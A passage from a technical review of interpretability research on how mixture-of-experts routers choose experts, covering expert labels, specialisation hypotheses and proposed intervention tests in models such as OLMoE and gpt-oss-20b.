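Herbst and colleagues found the same fault in their own failures. They labeled one expert in OLMoE's last layer as predicting verbs of "achievement and overcoming". The explainer's examples included a few striking verbs, such as "defeat" and "prevail", but the expert also handled ordinary ones, such as "pull" and "call". The label reads like a good explanation, but it matched only one of the ten positive examples and would be wrong for most of the expert's tokens.

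The researchers also tested whether labels predict routing on new text. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, Gemini wrote 20 test cases from the label alone, marking a word that should go to the expert and a word the expert should promote. The router consistently sent the marked words to the expert. In 80% of test cases written for other experts, it did not select the expert. The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a typical OLMoE expert is not selected for 87.5% of tokens anyway. When a marked word had several tokens, the researchers used the one with the highest routing weight, which makes a match more likely. The result still shows that many labels capture some of the contexts in which the router uses the expert.

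### What 0.49 means for a single choice

RouterInterp's explanation score of 0.49 measures how well a description of an expert separates passages in which the router used that expert from passages in which it did not. It is not the share of individual routing choices explained, which Lasy and colleagues don't report. The closest figure is the recall of 0.64, but it counts passages, and a passage counts as recognised if any one of its highlighted tokens fits the description. The share of individual tokens that fit could be considerably lower.

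The negative passages contain no tokens sent to the expert, which makes the test easier than explaining a single choice. If the router sent each token to an expert with probability 1/8, independently of other tokens, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would have no token for that expert. Real selections cluster by context, so the true share is probably higher, but such passages are still likely to be quite unlike the expert's usual text. The scorer only has to tell them apart from passages where the router chose the expert, not work out why it sent one word of a sentence to the expert and the next word elsewhere.

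Even when a description fits, it can suggest the wrong reason. For the word "diode" in a patent, the entries about electronic components and technical writing in expert 2's description both fit. The features' contributions to the margin on that token could show which entry mattered, but the scoring doesn't use them.

For a more direct measurement, a researcher could take a random sample of the router's choices, list the features that contributed most to each chosen expert's margin over its rival, and check whether those features alone would have kept the expert ahead. A reader would then judge whether the features' labels fit the passage. The share of choices that pass both checks would reasonably estimate how often the features give a readable reason. No one seems to have published such figures for any model.

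*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) is the closest study, though it tests whether a router's individual choices were good rather than whether features explain them. It compares the experts the router selected for a token with random sets of the same number of experts. The measure is how much probability the model then gives to the next token of a correct solution to a reasoning problem. Where the model was confident, the router's choices tended to be good. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard problems, the router's preferences barely predicted which experts would help, and better selections existed. These results held for gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

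That result means that, on uncertain tokens, an expert's ability to handle what the token requires often doesn't explain why the router chose it. A feature's contribution to the margin can still explain the choice, because it describes what the router responded to, not whether the response was useful.

It is also unclear how well the descriptions apply to text the model writes, because Lasy and colleagues collected and tested them on the Pile, a collection of existing text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that deep layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for unrelated prompts, but that this similarity disappeared as the model wrote its answer. When they kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on answers.

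### One domain or many unrelated features

One expert handles both injuries and electronic components, which seem unrelated. If this is typical, explaining a routing choice requires finding out which of the expert's unrelated subjects was present for that token. A general reason such as "this is medical text" could cover most of an expert's tokens if each expert had one coherent domain.

Text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many. Lasy and colleagues defend the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, which says that an expert handles a collection of largely unrelated features. The alternative, which they call the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, says that the topics and constructions an expert handles are related, as anatomy, diseases and surgery are.

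One of two theoretical arguments extends the idea of superposition from neurons to experts. An expert could apply one set of operations to injuries and another to circuits, and the two would seldom interfere because few texts are about both. Anatomy and surgery appear together much more often, so the operations for them would interfere more if they shared an expert.

But related topics may also need similar processing, in which case putting them in one expert saves parameters. The argument doesn't establish which effect is larger. Because the router is linear, it can't easily send two related topics to different experts if their inputs are nearly the same.

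The other argument concerns load balancing. A small training batch covers few subjects, so if the load-balancing loss pushes the router to use all experts evenly within each batch, the router has to spread each subject's tokens over many experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite a 2025 experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which models balanced over small batches used the same experts for different topics. They suggest that the router can't learn the directions that distinguish topics because what the tokens in a small batch have in common changes from batch to batch.

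This is a good argument against experts that specialise by subject, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of coherent expert. A router could balance a batch of medical text by sending verbs to one expert and punctuation to another. The argument also depends on batch size. OLMoE's batches contained about 4 million tokens, which should cover many subjects unless the loss was computed on smaller portions. OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss-20b.

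### Counting the themes of an expert

To test the two hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features of each expert and had a language model describe each feature separately. They converted the descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model, grouped them into about 50 clusters, and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. The one-domain view, as they state it, predicts a single cluster. Assigning features to clusters at random would give

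$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The averages were 11.3 clusters for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B.

These counts are far above 1, but a prediction of exactly 1 is too strict. With 50 clusters, a field such as programming probably spans several, so an expert devoted to programming could easily have features in five or six. RouterInterp also lists each feature under only one expert, which can split related features among several experts and make each expert look more varied than it is.

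The counts are also below 16.6, which Lasy and colleagues acknowledge as a sign of some coherence. Drawing 20 features at random from 14 or 15 equally common clusters would cover about 11 of them. By this rough measure, an expert's features are spread over less than a third of the available clusters.

However, the figure of 16.6 assumes that the clusters are equal in size. If five of the 50 clusters contained half of all features, random assignment would give 13.4, and some of the apparent coherence would disappear. Shuffling the actual features between experts and counting again would give a better baseline. Until someone does this, the counts rule out very narrow experts but don't show how much more coherent experts are than random collections.

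The features of expert 2 may also have something in common that comparing their topics would miss. Several of the printed examples are pieces of longer words split by the tokenizer, such as "bruis", "haemat", "rect" (from "rectifiers") and "Le" (from the microscope maker Leitz). Part of this expert's role could be to process fragments of rare words, whatever the subject. A few examples aren't enough to establish this, but two features with unrelated descriptions may still have the same function.

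### Sixteen kinds of text

In a second test, which doesn't depend on dictionary features, Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, including scientific papers, legal texts and code, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert and each part, they divided the part's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means the expert receives tokens from that part in proportion to the part's size. If each part had dedicated experts, most ratios would be close to 0 and a few would be very high.

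In layers 4, 12 and 20, the values were concentrated around 1. Only a few experts were chosen much more often for code from GitHub or papers from arXiv. An earlier study of Mixtral had found a similar lack of specialisation. This is strong evidence against experts specialising by source, but weak evidence about finer specialisation. An expert that receives all closing brackets, or all place names, would be coherent and could still have values near 1.

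Researchers disagree about how common specialised experts are. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that handle the structure of reasoning and syntax, while other experts contribute domain knowledge. It concludes that specialisation is much less common than people believe. Do, Le and Tran, in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, report evidence from ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters that domain-specific experts exist.

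These findings are compatible if some experts receive a disproportionate share of one domain's tokens but few receive only that domain's tokens. Lasy and colleagues make this distinction about experts for particular languages. Suppose 1% of all text is Spanish and one expert receives every Spanish token. If that expert receives an eighth of all tokens, only 8% of the tokens it receives are Spanish. "The text is Spanish" would be a good reason for sending a Spanish token to this expert, but a poor description of the expert.

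### Experts that one label fits

Herbst and colleagues argue that a whole expert can be described by what it does rather than what subject it covers, and they call such experts "task experts". For example, an expert may work only in LaTeX, but its task is to close brackets. To measure this, they grouped the vocabulary into up to 5,000 clusters of similar tokens. They then compared each expert with the average of its layer, both for the tokens it receives and for the tokens its output promotes. A score of 0 means the expert is no different from the average, and 1 means there is no overlap. These are the scores for three OLMoE experts with 5,000 clusters.

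| Expert's label, shortened | Tokens received | Tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in LaTeX | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Terms from role-playing games | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Names from Asia and Africa | 0.176 | 0.130 |

Two of the three experts are much more distinctive in the tokens they promote than in the tokens they receive. The expert for role-playing games mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into" when game terms are likely to follow. Its label summarizes its effect well, but "the token is a term from a game" would usually be the wrong reason for the router's choice. The scores for received tokens ignore context, so low scores don't mean that the router chooses at random. "The text is about a game, and a game term may come next" could be a good reason.

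Layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B has other coherent experts besides the Java expert that Zhuo and colleagues identified from its output features. Feature descriptions matched the expert's theme in 79% of cases for an expert in front-end web development, 78% for one in geometry, and 59% for one in arithmetic and polynomials. Between 2% and 7% of the descriptions of other experts' features matched the same themes. A language model gave each of the layer's 128 experts a short label and sorted the labels into 11 groups. The largest group was computing, with 28 experts. Three groups, with 36 experts in total, covered the form of the text, language, and names and identifiers rather than subjects.

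These experts may look more coherent than those of Lasy and colleagues for several reasons. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and gpt-oss-20b has 32, so each expert has fewer topics to cover. The method also keeps only features for which one expert supplies at least a fifth of the activation, which excludes features that experts contribute to more evenly. An expert can also write coherent features on some of its tokens while receiving many other tokens. The shares of matching descriptions are available for only four experts, which may be among the clearest cases.

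Coherence is probably better treated as a matter of degree than as a choice between two hypotheses. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, which uses sparse autoencoder features to measure how specialised a model's experts are. Specialisation did not rise steadily during training or keep increasing as models got better at predicting text. The paper suggests that there is an optimal level. If so, better models won't necessarily have experts that are easier to describe, and a description written for one training checkpoint may not fit a later one.

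### Sequences of experts across layers

Ye and colleagues accept that single experts handle unrelated things and propose using the sequence of experts that a token visits as the unit instead. Even if the expert in one layer receives tokens about both injuries and electronics, the expert in the next layer may receive tokens about only one of these, together with something else. Each additional layer narrows what a token on a given path can be.

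Ye and colleagues recorded the highest-scoring expert at each of layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. They then grouped tokens that had the same nine experts in the same order. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, 海外 and 境外. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese word for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat. A third contained "Adidas", "McDonald" and the Chinese name of the computer maker Lenovo. They say these examples are representative of thousands of groups, but they don't report what share of all tokens belongs to such a group.

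This share matters because there are 32<sup>9</sup>, or about 35 trillion, possible paths. Many of the 10 million tokens could be the only one on their path, which would leave the method no group of tokens from which to read a meaning. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths, even in a model with ordinary routers, but with so many possible paths, that would be true of any sample. It would be more useful to know how many tokens share their path with, say, at least ten tokens from other documents.

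To find out what the groups depend on, Ye and colleagues repeated the analysis with clusters in place of experts. At each layer, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters using only the router-visible part of the stream, only the invisible part, or the whole stream. They grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters at all nine layers and sampled 100 groups of each kind. In all three cases, an automatic check rated at least 95% of the groups as interpretable. They removed the rest and counted the distinct tokens among ten samples from each remaining group.

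| Part of the stream | Distinct tokens among ten |
|---|---|
| Router-visible part | 4.3 |
| Invisible part | 1.1 |
| Whole stream | 1.4 |

Groups based on the invisible part are easy to interpret because they nearly always consist of one repeated token. Groups based on the visible part are more interesting because they bring together different tokens with a similar function. But with 4.3 distinct tokens among ten, most samples still repeat a token already in the group, and the count treats "exhibition" and "Exhibition" as different. The visible part also has at most 32 of the stream's 2,880 dimensions, so it probably retains less detail about the token's identity. Clustering on 32 random directions of the stream in the same way would show how much of the difference is due to the router's choice of directions.

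A path describes a token better than a single expert does, but it doesn't give a reason for any one choice on that path. The choices at layers 13 to 16 can't explain why the router at layer 12 chose its expert, because they come later. The earlier choices may help predict it, but the router doesn't receive them as input. The paths also include only the top expert at each layer, although gpt-oss-20b selects four, so they don't explain why the router chose the other three. Ye and colleagues did not have a language model describe the paths and then predict from the descriptions which tokens follow them, so paths have no explanation score to compare with RouterInterp's 0.49.

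## Testing explanations by intervention

A router may still choose an expert after the largest positive contribution to that expert's routing margin is removed, even if every listed contribution is correct and together they add up exactly to the margin. This can happen because the contributions describe a sum the model has already computed, and removing one changes other quantities that are held fixed in the list.

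### Why removing a term can have a different effect

Removing a term $z$ first changes the RMSNorm divisor from $\mathrm{RMS}(h')$ to $\mathrm{RMS}(h'-z)$. If $z$ accounts for three quarters of the stream's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, the divisor halves and all remaining contributions double. A router without biases still ranks the experts as the list implies, but in gpt-oss-20b, whose router has biases, the biases then count for half as much relative to everything else.

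Taking a gradient through the normalisation doesn't solve this. Scaling the whole stream leaves the router's input unchanged, so the gradient-based contributions of all terms add up to zero instead of the margin. Each contribution may be accurate for a small change in its term, but they can't all be accurate for removing a term completely.

The rival that sets the selection threshold can change too, and this can even reverse a term's apparent effect. Suppose a router selects one expert, and we remove a feature while holding the divisor fixed:

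| Expert | Logit | Feature's contribution | Logit without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| C | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |

Expert A beats its rival B by 0.5, and the feature contributes −1.0 to that margin. Removing the feature would make a third expert, C, win by 0.4, although the list of contributions implies that A would win by 1.5. The router therefore selects A only because the feature is present, even though the feature seems to count against A.

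Top-k selection causes a further problem when we measure effects after the router. As we gradually shrink a term, the logits change smoothly, but the selected experts can change abruptly. When expert $q$ replaces expert $e$, their logits are equal, so both have the same weight $g$, and the layer's output jumps by $g\,(E_q(x) - E_e(x))$. Derivatives on either side of the switch don't include this jump.

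Components in early layers also affect a router indirectly, through the heads and experts in between. A component's direct effect is how much the router's margin falls when its output is subtracted only from that router's input. Its total effect is how much the margin falls when the output is removed where the component writes it and the rest of the model is run again. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. For example, an expert in layer 1 might add 2.0 to a margin in layer 10 directly, but also cause an expert in layer 4 to subtract 1.8. The layer 1 expert's total effect would then be only 0.2.

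The experiments on expert 9 in OLMoE's layer 1 show the difference. Setting the expert's output to zero in the running model removed the influence of layer 4 as well as that of layer 1. When Li and colleagues instead deleted only the expert's contributions to later routers and restored the original outputs of the expert layers, only the influence of layer 1 disappeared. This result was inevitable because the deleted contributions made up that influence.

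If removing a feature changes the router's choice of expert, the new expert adds a different output to the residual stream. This alters the input of every later router, so one removal can change the routing in several layers.

### How much later switches matter

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these later switches affect a model's answer. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects eight of 256 experts per layer, and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it, which selects eight of 128. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one selected expert with an unselected one in up to three layers, then measured the change in the logit gap between the reference answer and its strongest competitor.

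To predict this change from derivatives, one can move gradually from the original experts' outputs ($t=0$) to the replacements' ($t=1$). If $f(t)$ is the logit gap along the way and later routers switch experts at the points $t_j$, then

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \left[f(t_j^+) - f(t_j^-)\right]$$

Gradient methods estimate the integral. They miss the sum of jumps, even if they recompute the routing at every step.

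The correction adds an estimate of the effect of later routers switching experts. Xu and colleagues run the model once without modification and record the outputs of selected and unselected experts, along with derivatives that link each expert layer to later router scores and to the answer. They use these to estimate the effect of a replacement twice, once letting later routers choose new experts and once keeping the original ones. They then add the difference between the two estimates to an ordinary second-order prediction, without fitting anything to the measured effects.

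The table shows the average prediction error for 32 combinations of two or three replacements on each of 24 questions. The actual changes averaged 0.108 in Qwen and 0.401 in Gemma.

| Prediction | Error, Qwen3.6 | Error, Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order gradient | 0.0687 | 0.1741 |
| Second-order, five steps | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| With correction for later switches | 0.0304 | 0.0717 |
| Second-order, five steps, later experts held fixed in the model | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

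The last row predicts a different quantity, because the researchers also kept the later experts fixed when they measured the actual effect. These effects were on average 91% to 93% as large as those with free routing, and derivatives predicted them almost perfectly. With free routing, using 20 steps instead of five barely improved the predictions. Together, these results are good evidence that later expert switches cause most of the error.

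At least one later selection changed in 91.5% of the combinations in Qwen and 83.5% in Gemma. On average, selections changed in about three layers in Qwen and two in Gemma. A larger comparison on 158 questions also included single replacements. In that comparison, the correction reduced the five-step method's error by 60–63% in Qwen and 22–47% in Gemma, depending on the question set.

The correction helps explain the error, but it is not yet a faster alternative to running the model. For one question in Qwen, predicting all 32 effects with it took about 112 seconds, while running the model with the replacements took 2.3 seconds. These results come from 32-bit arithmetic, but in earlier bfloat16 measurements the correction reduced the error by only 6% in Qwen and 14% in Gemma.

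Xu and colleagues report accuracy only for the answer's logits. Their method also computes the expected changes in later router scores, so it could be tested on how well it predicts which experts drop out.

### Does an attention head choose the experts?

*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* is the clearest attempt to show that attention heads control routing. Li, Wang and colleagues studied Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and Mixtral on factual prompts, such as one asking for the capital of Canada. They describe a correlation of 0.68 as a link between attention heads and experts, but the pair printed with this value is two experts, number 10 in layer 18 and number 59 in layer 20. This may be a misprint, since the paper also lists head 10 in layer 18 as important. The other pair they report, a head and an expert in layer 23, has a correlation of 0.62.

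In an experiment to establish causation, suppressing attention head 12 in layer 19 of Qwen1.5-MoE reduced the average routing probability of the top four experts by 54% and the model's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) by 29%. MRR is the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank among the predicted tokens, so it is 1 if the correct answer always comes first.

Neither result shows that the head determined which experts ran. Four experts can lose probability and still be the top four. The head's output also reaches later layers and the final prediction, so suppressing it could make the answers worse without changing which experts are selected. The researchers could have isolated this effect by suppressing the head while forcing the model to use its original experts. They also didn't compare this head with a randomly chosen one in their causal analysis, so we don't know whether a 54% drop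 is unusual.

They then forced the model to use expert 59 in layer 20 regardless of its router score, and this "recovered 85% of the original MRR". Suppressing the head had left 71% of the original MRR, so if the head was still suppressed, forcing the expert recovered only about half of the loss.

The loss of expert 59 probably did not cause most of the damage. This expert ranked first for questions about birthplaces and capital cities, but when the researchers excluded it from the otherwise intact model in another experiment, MRR fell only from 0.85 to 0.84 for birthplaces and from 0.71 to 0.68 for capitals. Forcing an expert to run can show that its output is useful, but not that a particular attention head normally causes the router to select it.

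The paper's last piece of evidence comes from integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. On average, the method linked 28% of the attribution for expert activations to specific attention heads. The paper's example is a route from head 13 in layer 22 to expert 48 in layer 21. As printed, this route can't be causal, because the experts in layer 21 run before the heads in layer 22. If the paper numbers layers from one for heads and from zero for experts, both are in the same layer and the route is possible. Otherwise, the example shows that the method can attribute an expert's activation to a head that couldn't have influenced it.

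The 28% is also hard to interpret because integrated gradients, like other derivative methods, have trouble with switches. For a smooth function, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and the baseline. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested this on OLMoE-1B-7B with 120 questions. When the model recomputed its routing along the path, the attributions missed the correct total by a large amount. Holding the routing fixed reduced the discrepancy substantially. Li, Wang and colleagues don't say in their causal analysis whether they recomputed the routing or held it fixed, or how close their attributions came to the correct total.

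### From an expert's averages to a single token

A different shortcut is to infer an expert's importance for one token from how it behaves in general. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this shortcut on OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They used four statistics that help developers decide which experts to delete from a model: how often the router selects the expert, the size of its activations, how much its activations vary, and its average routing weight when selected.

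The experiment tested each statistic on 200 tokens at each of five layers per model. At every token, it measured how much the next-token loss rose after removing only the selected expert with the highest value of the statistic, and then after removing only the one with the lowest. If the statistic predicts importance, removing the highest-valued expert should usually raise the loss more.

It did not do so reliably in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The effect size (the mean difference in damage divided by its standard deviation) was always below 0.23, and no result passed both of the study's significance tests after correction for multiple comparisons. With 200 tokens, each estimate is uncertain by about ±0.14, so small effects remain possible.

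As a control, the researchers ranked experts by their routing weight on the token itself. They found an effect of 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer, which they present as the one signal that survived correction. But it passed only one of their two tests at the corrected threshold of 0.01, with p-values of 0.0013 and 0.019. They had dismissed an effect of 0.222 in Qwen1.5-MoE as noise because it failed the second test. They therefore overstate the control's evidence that a token's own routing weight predicts an expert's importance better than the averages do.

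An expert's routing weight seems to indicate how much the expert changes the residual stream. In each tested layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the correlation across the 60 experts between routing weight and the size of the change caused by removing the expert was 0.56 to 0.74. But a large change in the stream often makes little difference to the prediction.

In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues also removed up to seven of a token's eight selected experts at a single layer, starting with those that had the highest weights. Removing seven raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats at the tested layers from 0 to 9, and by 0.431 nats at layer 15. Most tokens were barely affected even at layer 15, where the median rise was below 0.02 nats, but the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats for the worst-affected 5%.

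The router's ranking can still matter across the model as a whole, despite this redundancy within one layer. When Li, Wang and colleagues restricted Qwen1.5-MoE to its shared experts and the top-ranked routed expert, MRR was 0.59, compared with 0.63 normally. With the second-ranked expert instead, it was 0.01.

Engmann and colleagues' results imply that when removing a feature makes the router drop an expert, the model's prediction may well stay the same. A test of why the router chose that expert should therefore measure the router's selection, not the loss or the final answer.

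### Which explanations have been tested

Few published decompositions have been tested by removing the terms they identify. The table lists the interventions relevant to each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Intervention | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of earlier experts (Li and colleagues) | Deleted the scores from each expert in OLMoE's layer 1 and ranked later experts again; set the outputs of three experts to zero | The other three models; how often individual experts drop out |
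| Contributions of attention heads (Li and colleagues) | Path patching from heads to the model's output | The heads' effect on routers |
| Control of routing by heads (Li, Wang and colleagues) | Suppressed one head; forced one expert | Other heads; whether the damage passes through routing |
| Support from dictionary features (Lasy and colleagues) | None in the running model | Whether removing the features changes the selection |

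The first row comes closest to a proper test, but deleting scores and re-ranking the experts captures only direct effects. Zeroing outputs also captures indirect effects, but Li and colleagues used it to see how the average pattern of influence between layers changed. Removing the router direction from experts' inputs in OLMoE doesn't belong in the table, because it happened after the router had chosen the experts.

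RouterInterp's attribution score estimates the effect of removing a feature, which Lasy and colleagues write would change the margin by approximately $-c_{ej}$. However, they set features to zero only in the input to their probes, so the model's own router never receives a changed stream. The estimate may be quite accurate, but neither the probes nor the explanation scores can show this.

How much we would learn from actually removing a feature depends on which activations the dictionary describes. If the dictionary was trained on the router's own input, we can calculate the new logits and any change of threshold with simple arithmetic. RouterInterp's dictionaries describe the stream before attention, so removing a feature also changes the token's attention and the normalisation, and these effects can't be determined from the router weights.

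### The missing test

A direct test would start with a random sample of the router's choices and one selected expert for each. For each choice, the researcher would add active features to a set $J$, starting with those that have the largest positive contributions to the expert's margin, until their total contribution exceeds the margin. According to the estimate, the router should no longer select the expert once the features in $J$ are removed.

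The next step is to subtract these features from the stream $h$ where the dictionary reads it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \sum_{j \in J} a_j d_j$$

The researcher would subtract the features from the real residual stream, which leaves the dictionary's reconstruction error in place. Replacing the stream with the reconstruction would remove that error, and the researcher might then credit the features with a change that its removal caused. After the subtraction, the researcher would recompute the layer's attention, normalisation and router scores, and count how often the expert is no longer among the top $k$. Repeating this with smaller sets of features, whose contributions add up to less than the margin, would show how often an expert drops out when it should stay according to the estimate.

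These counts should be compared with a control that removes randomly chosen active features for each token, scaled so that the subtracted vector is as long as the one in the original test. Removing almost anything can flip a choice with a tiny margin, so the results should be reported separately for small and large margins.

Matching length alone is a lenient control. A router's scores depend on so few directions that most random features would hardly change them, and the named features would easily have a larger effect because the researcher selected them for changing the scores. A second control should therefore match the size of the change in the centred router-visible part. This would show whether the named features matter more than other features that can affect the router's scores.

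The test could also check the written reasons. A person or a language model would pick the active features whose labels match the expert's description, without seeing the features' contributions. If removing these features made the expert drop out no more often than removing the controls did, the description would be readable but would not explain the choice.

The results would depend on whether a feature is removed only on the token being explained or on earlier tokens too, since attention may bring the same information back. They would also depend on how to treat an expert that stays selected after the removal. In that case, the estimate of the removal's effect was wrong, but the feature may still have supported the expert, with another feature taking over when it was gone. Removing features one at a time and then in groups would help to distinguish this from a feature that never supported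 the expert.

No one seems to have published results of such a test, although gpt-oss-20b, its dictionaries and RouterInterp's code are all public. The test would require no training, and the researcher would recompute only one layer for each removal.
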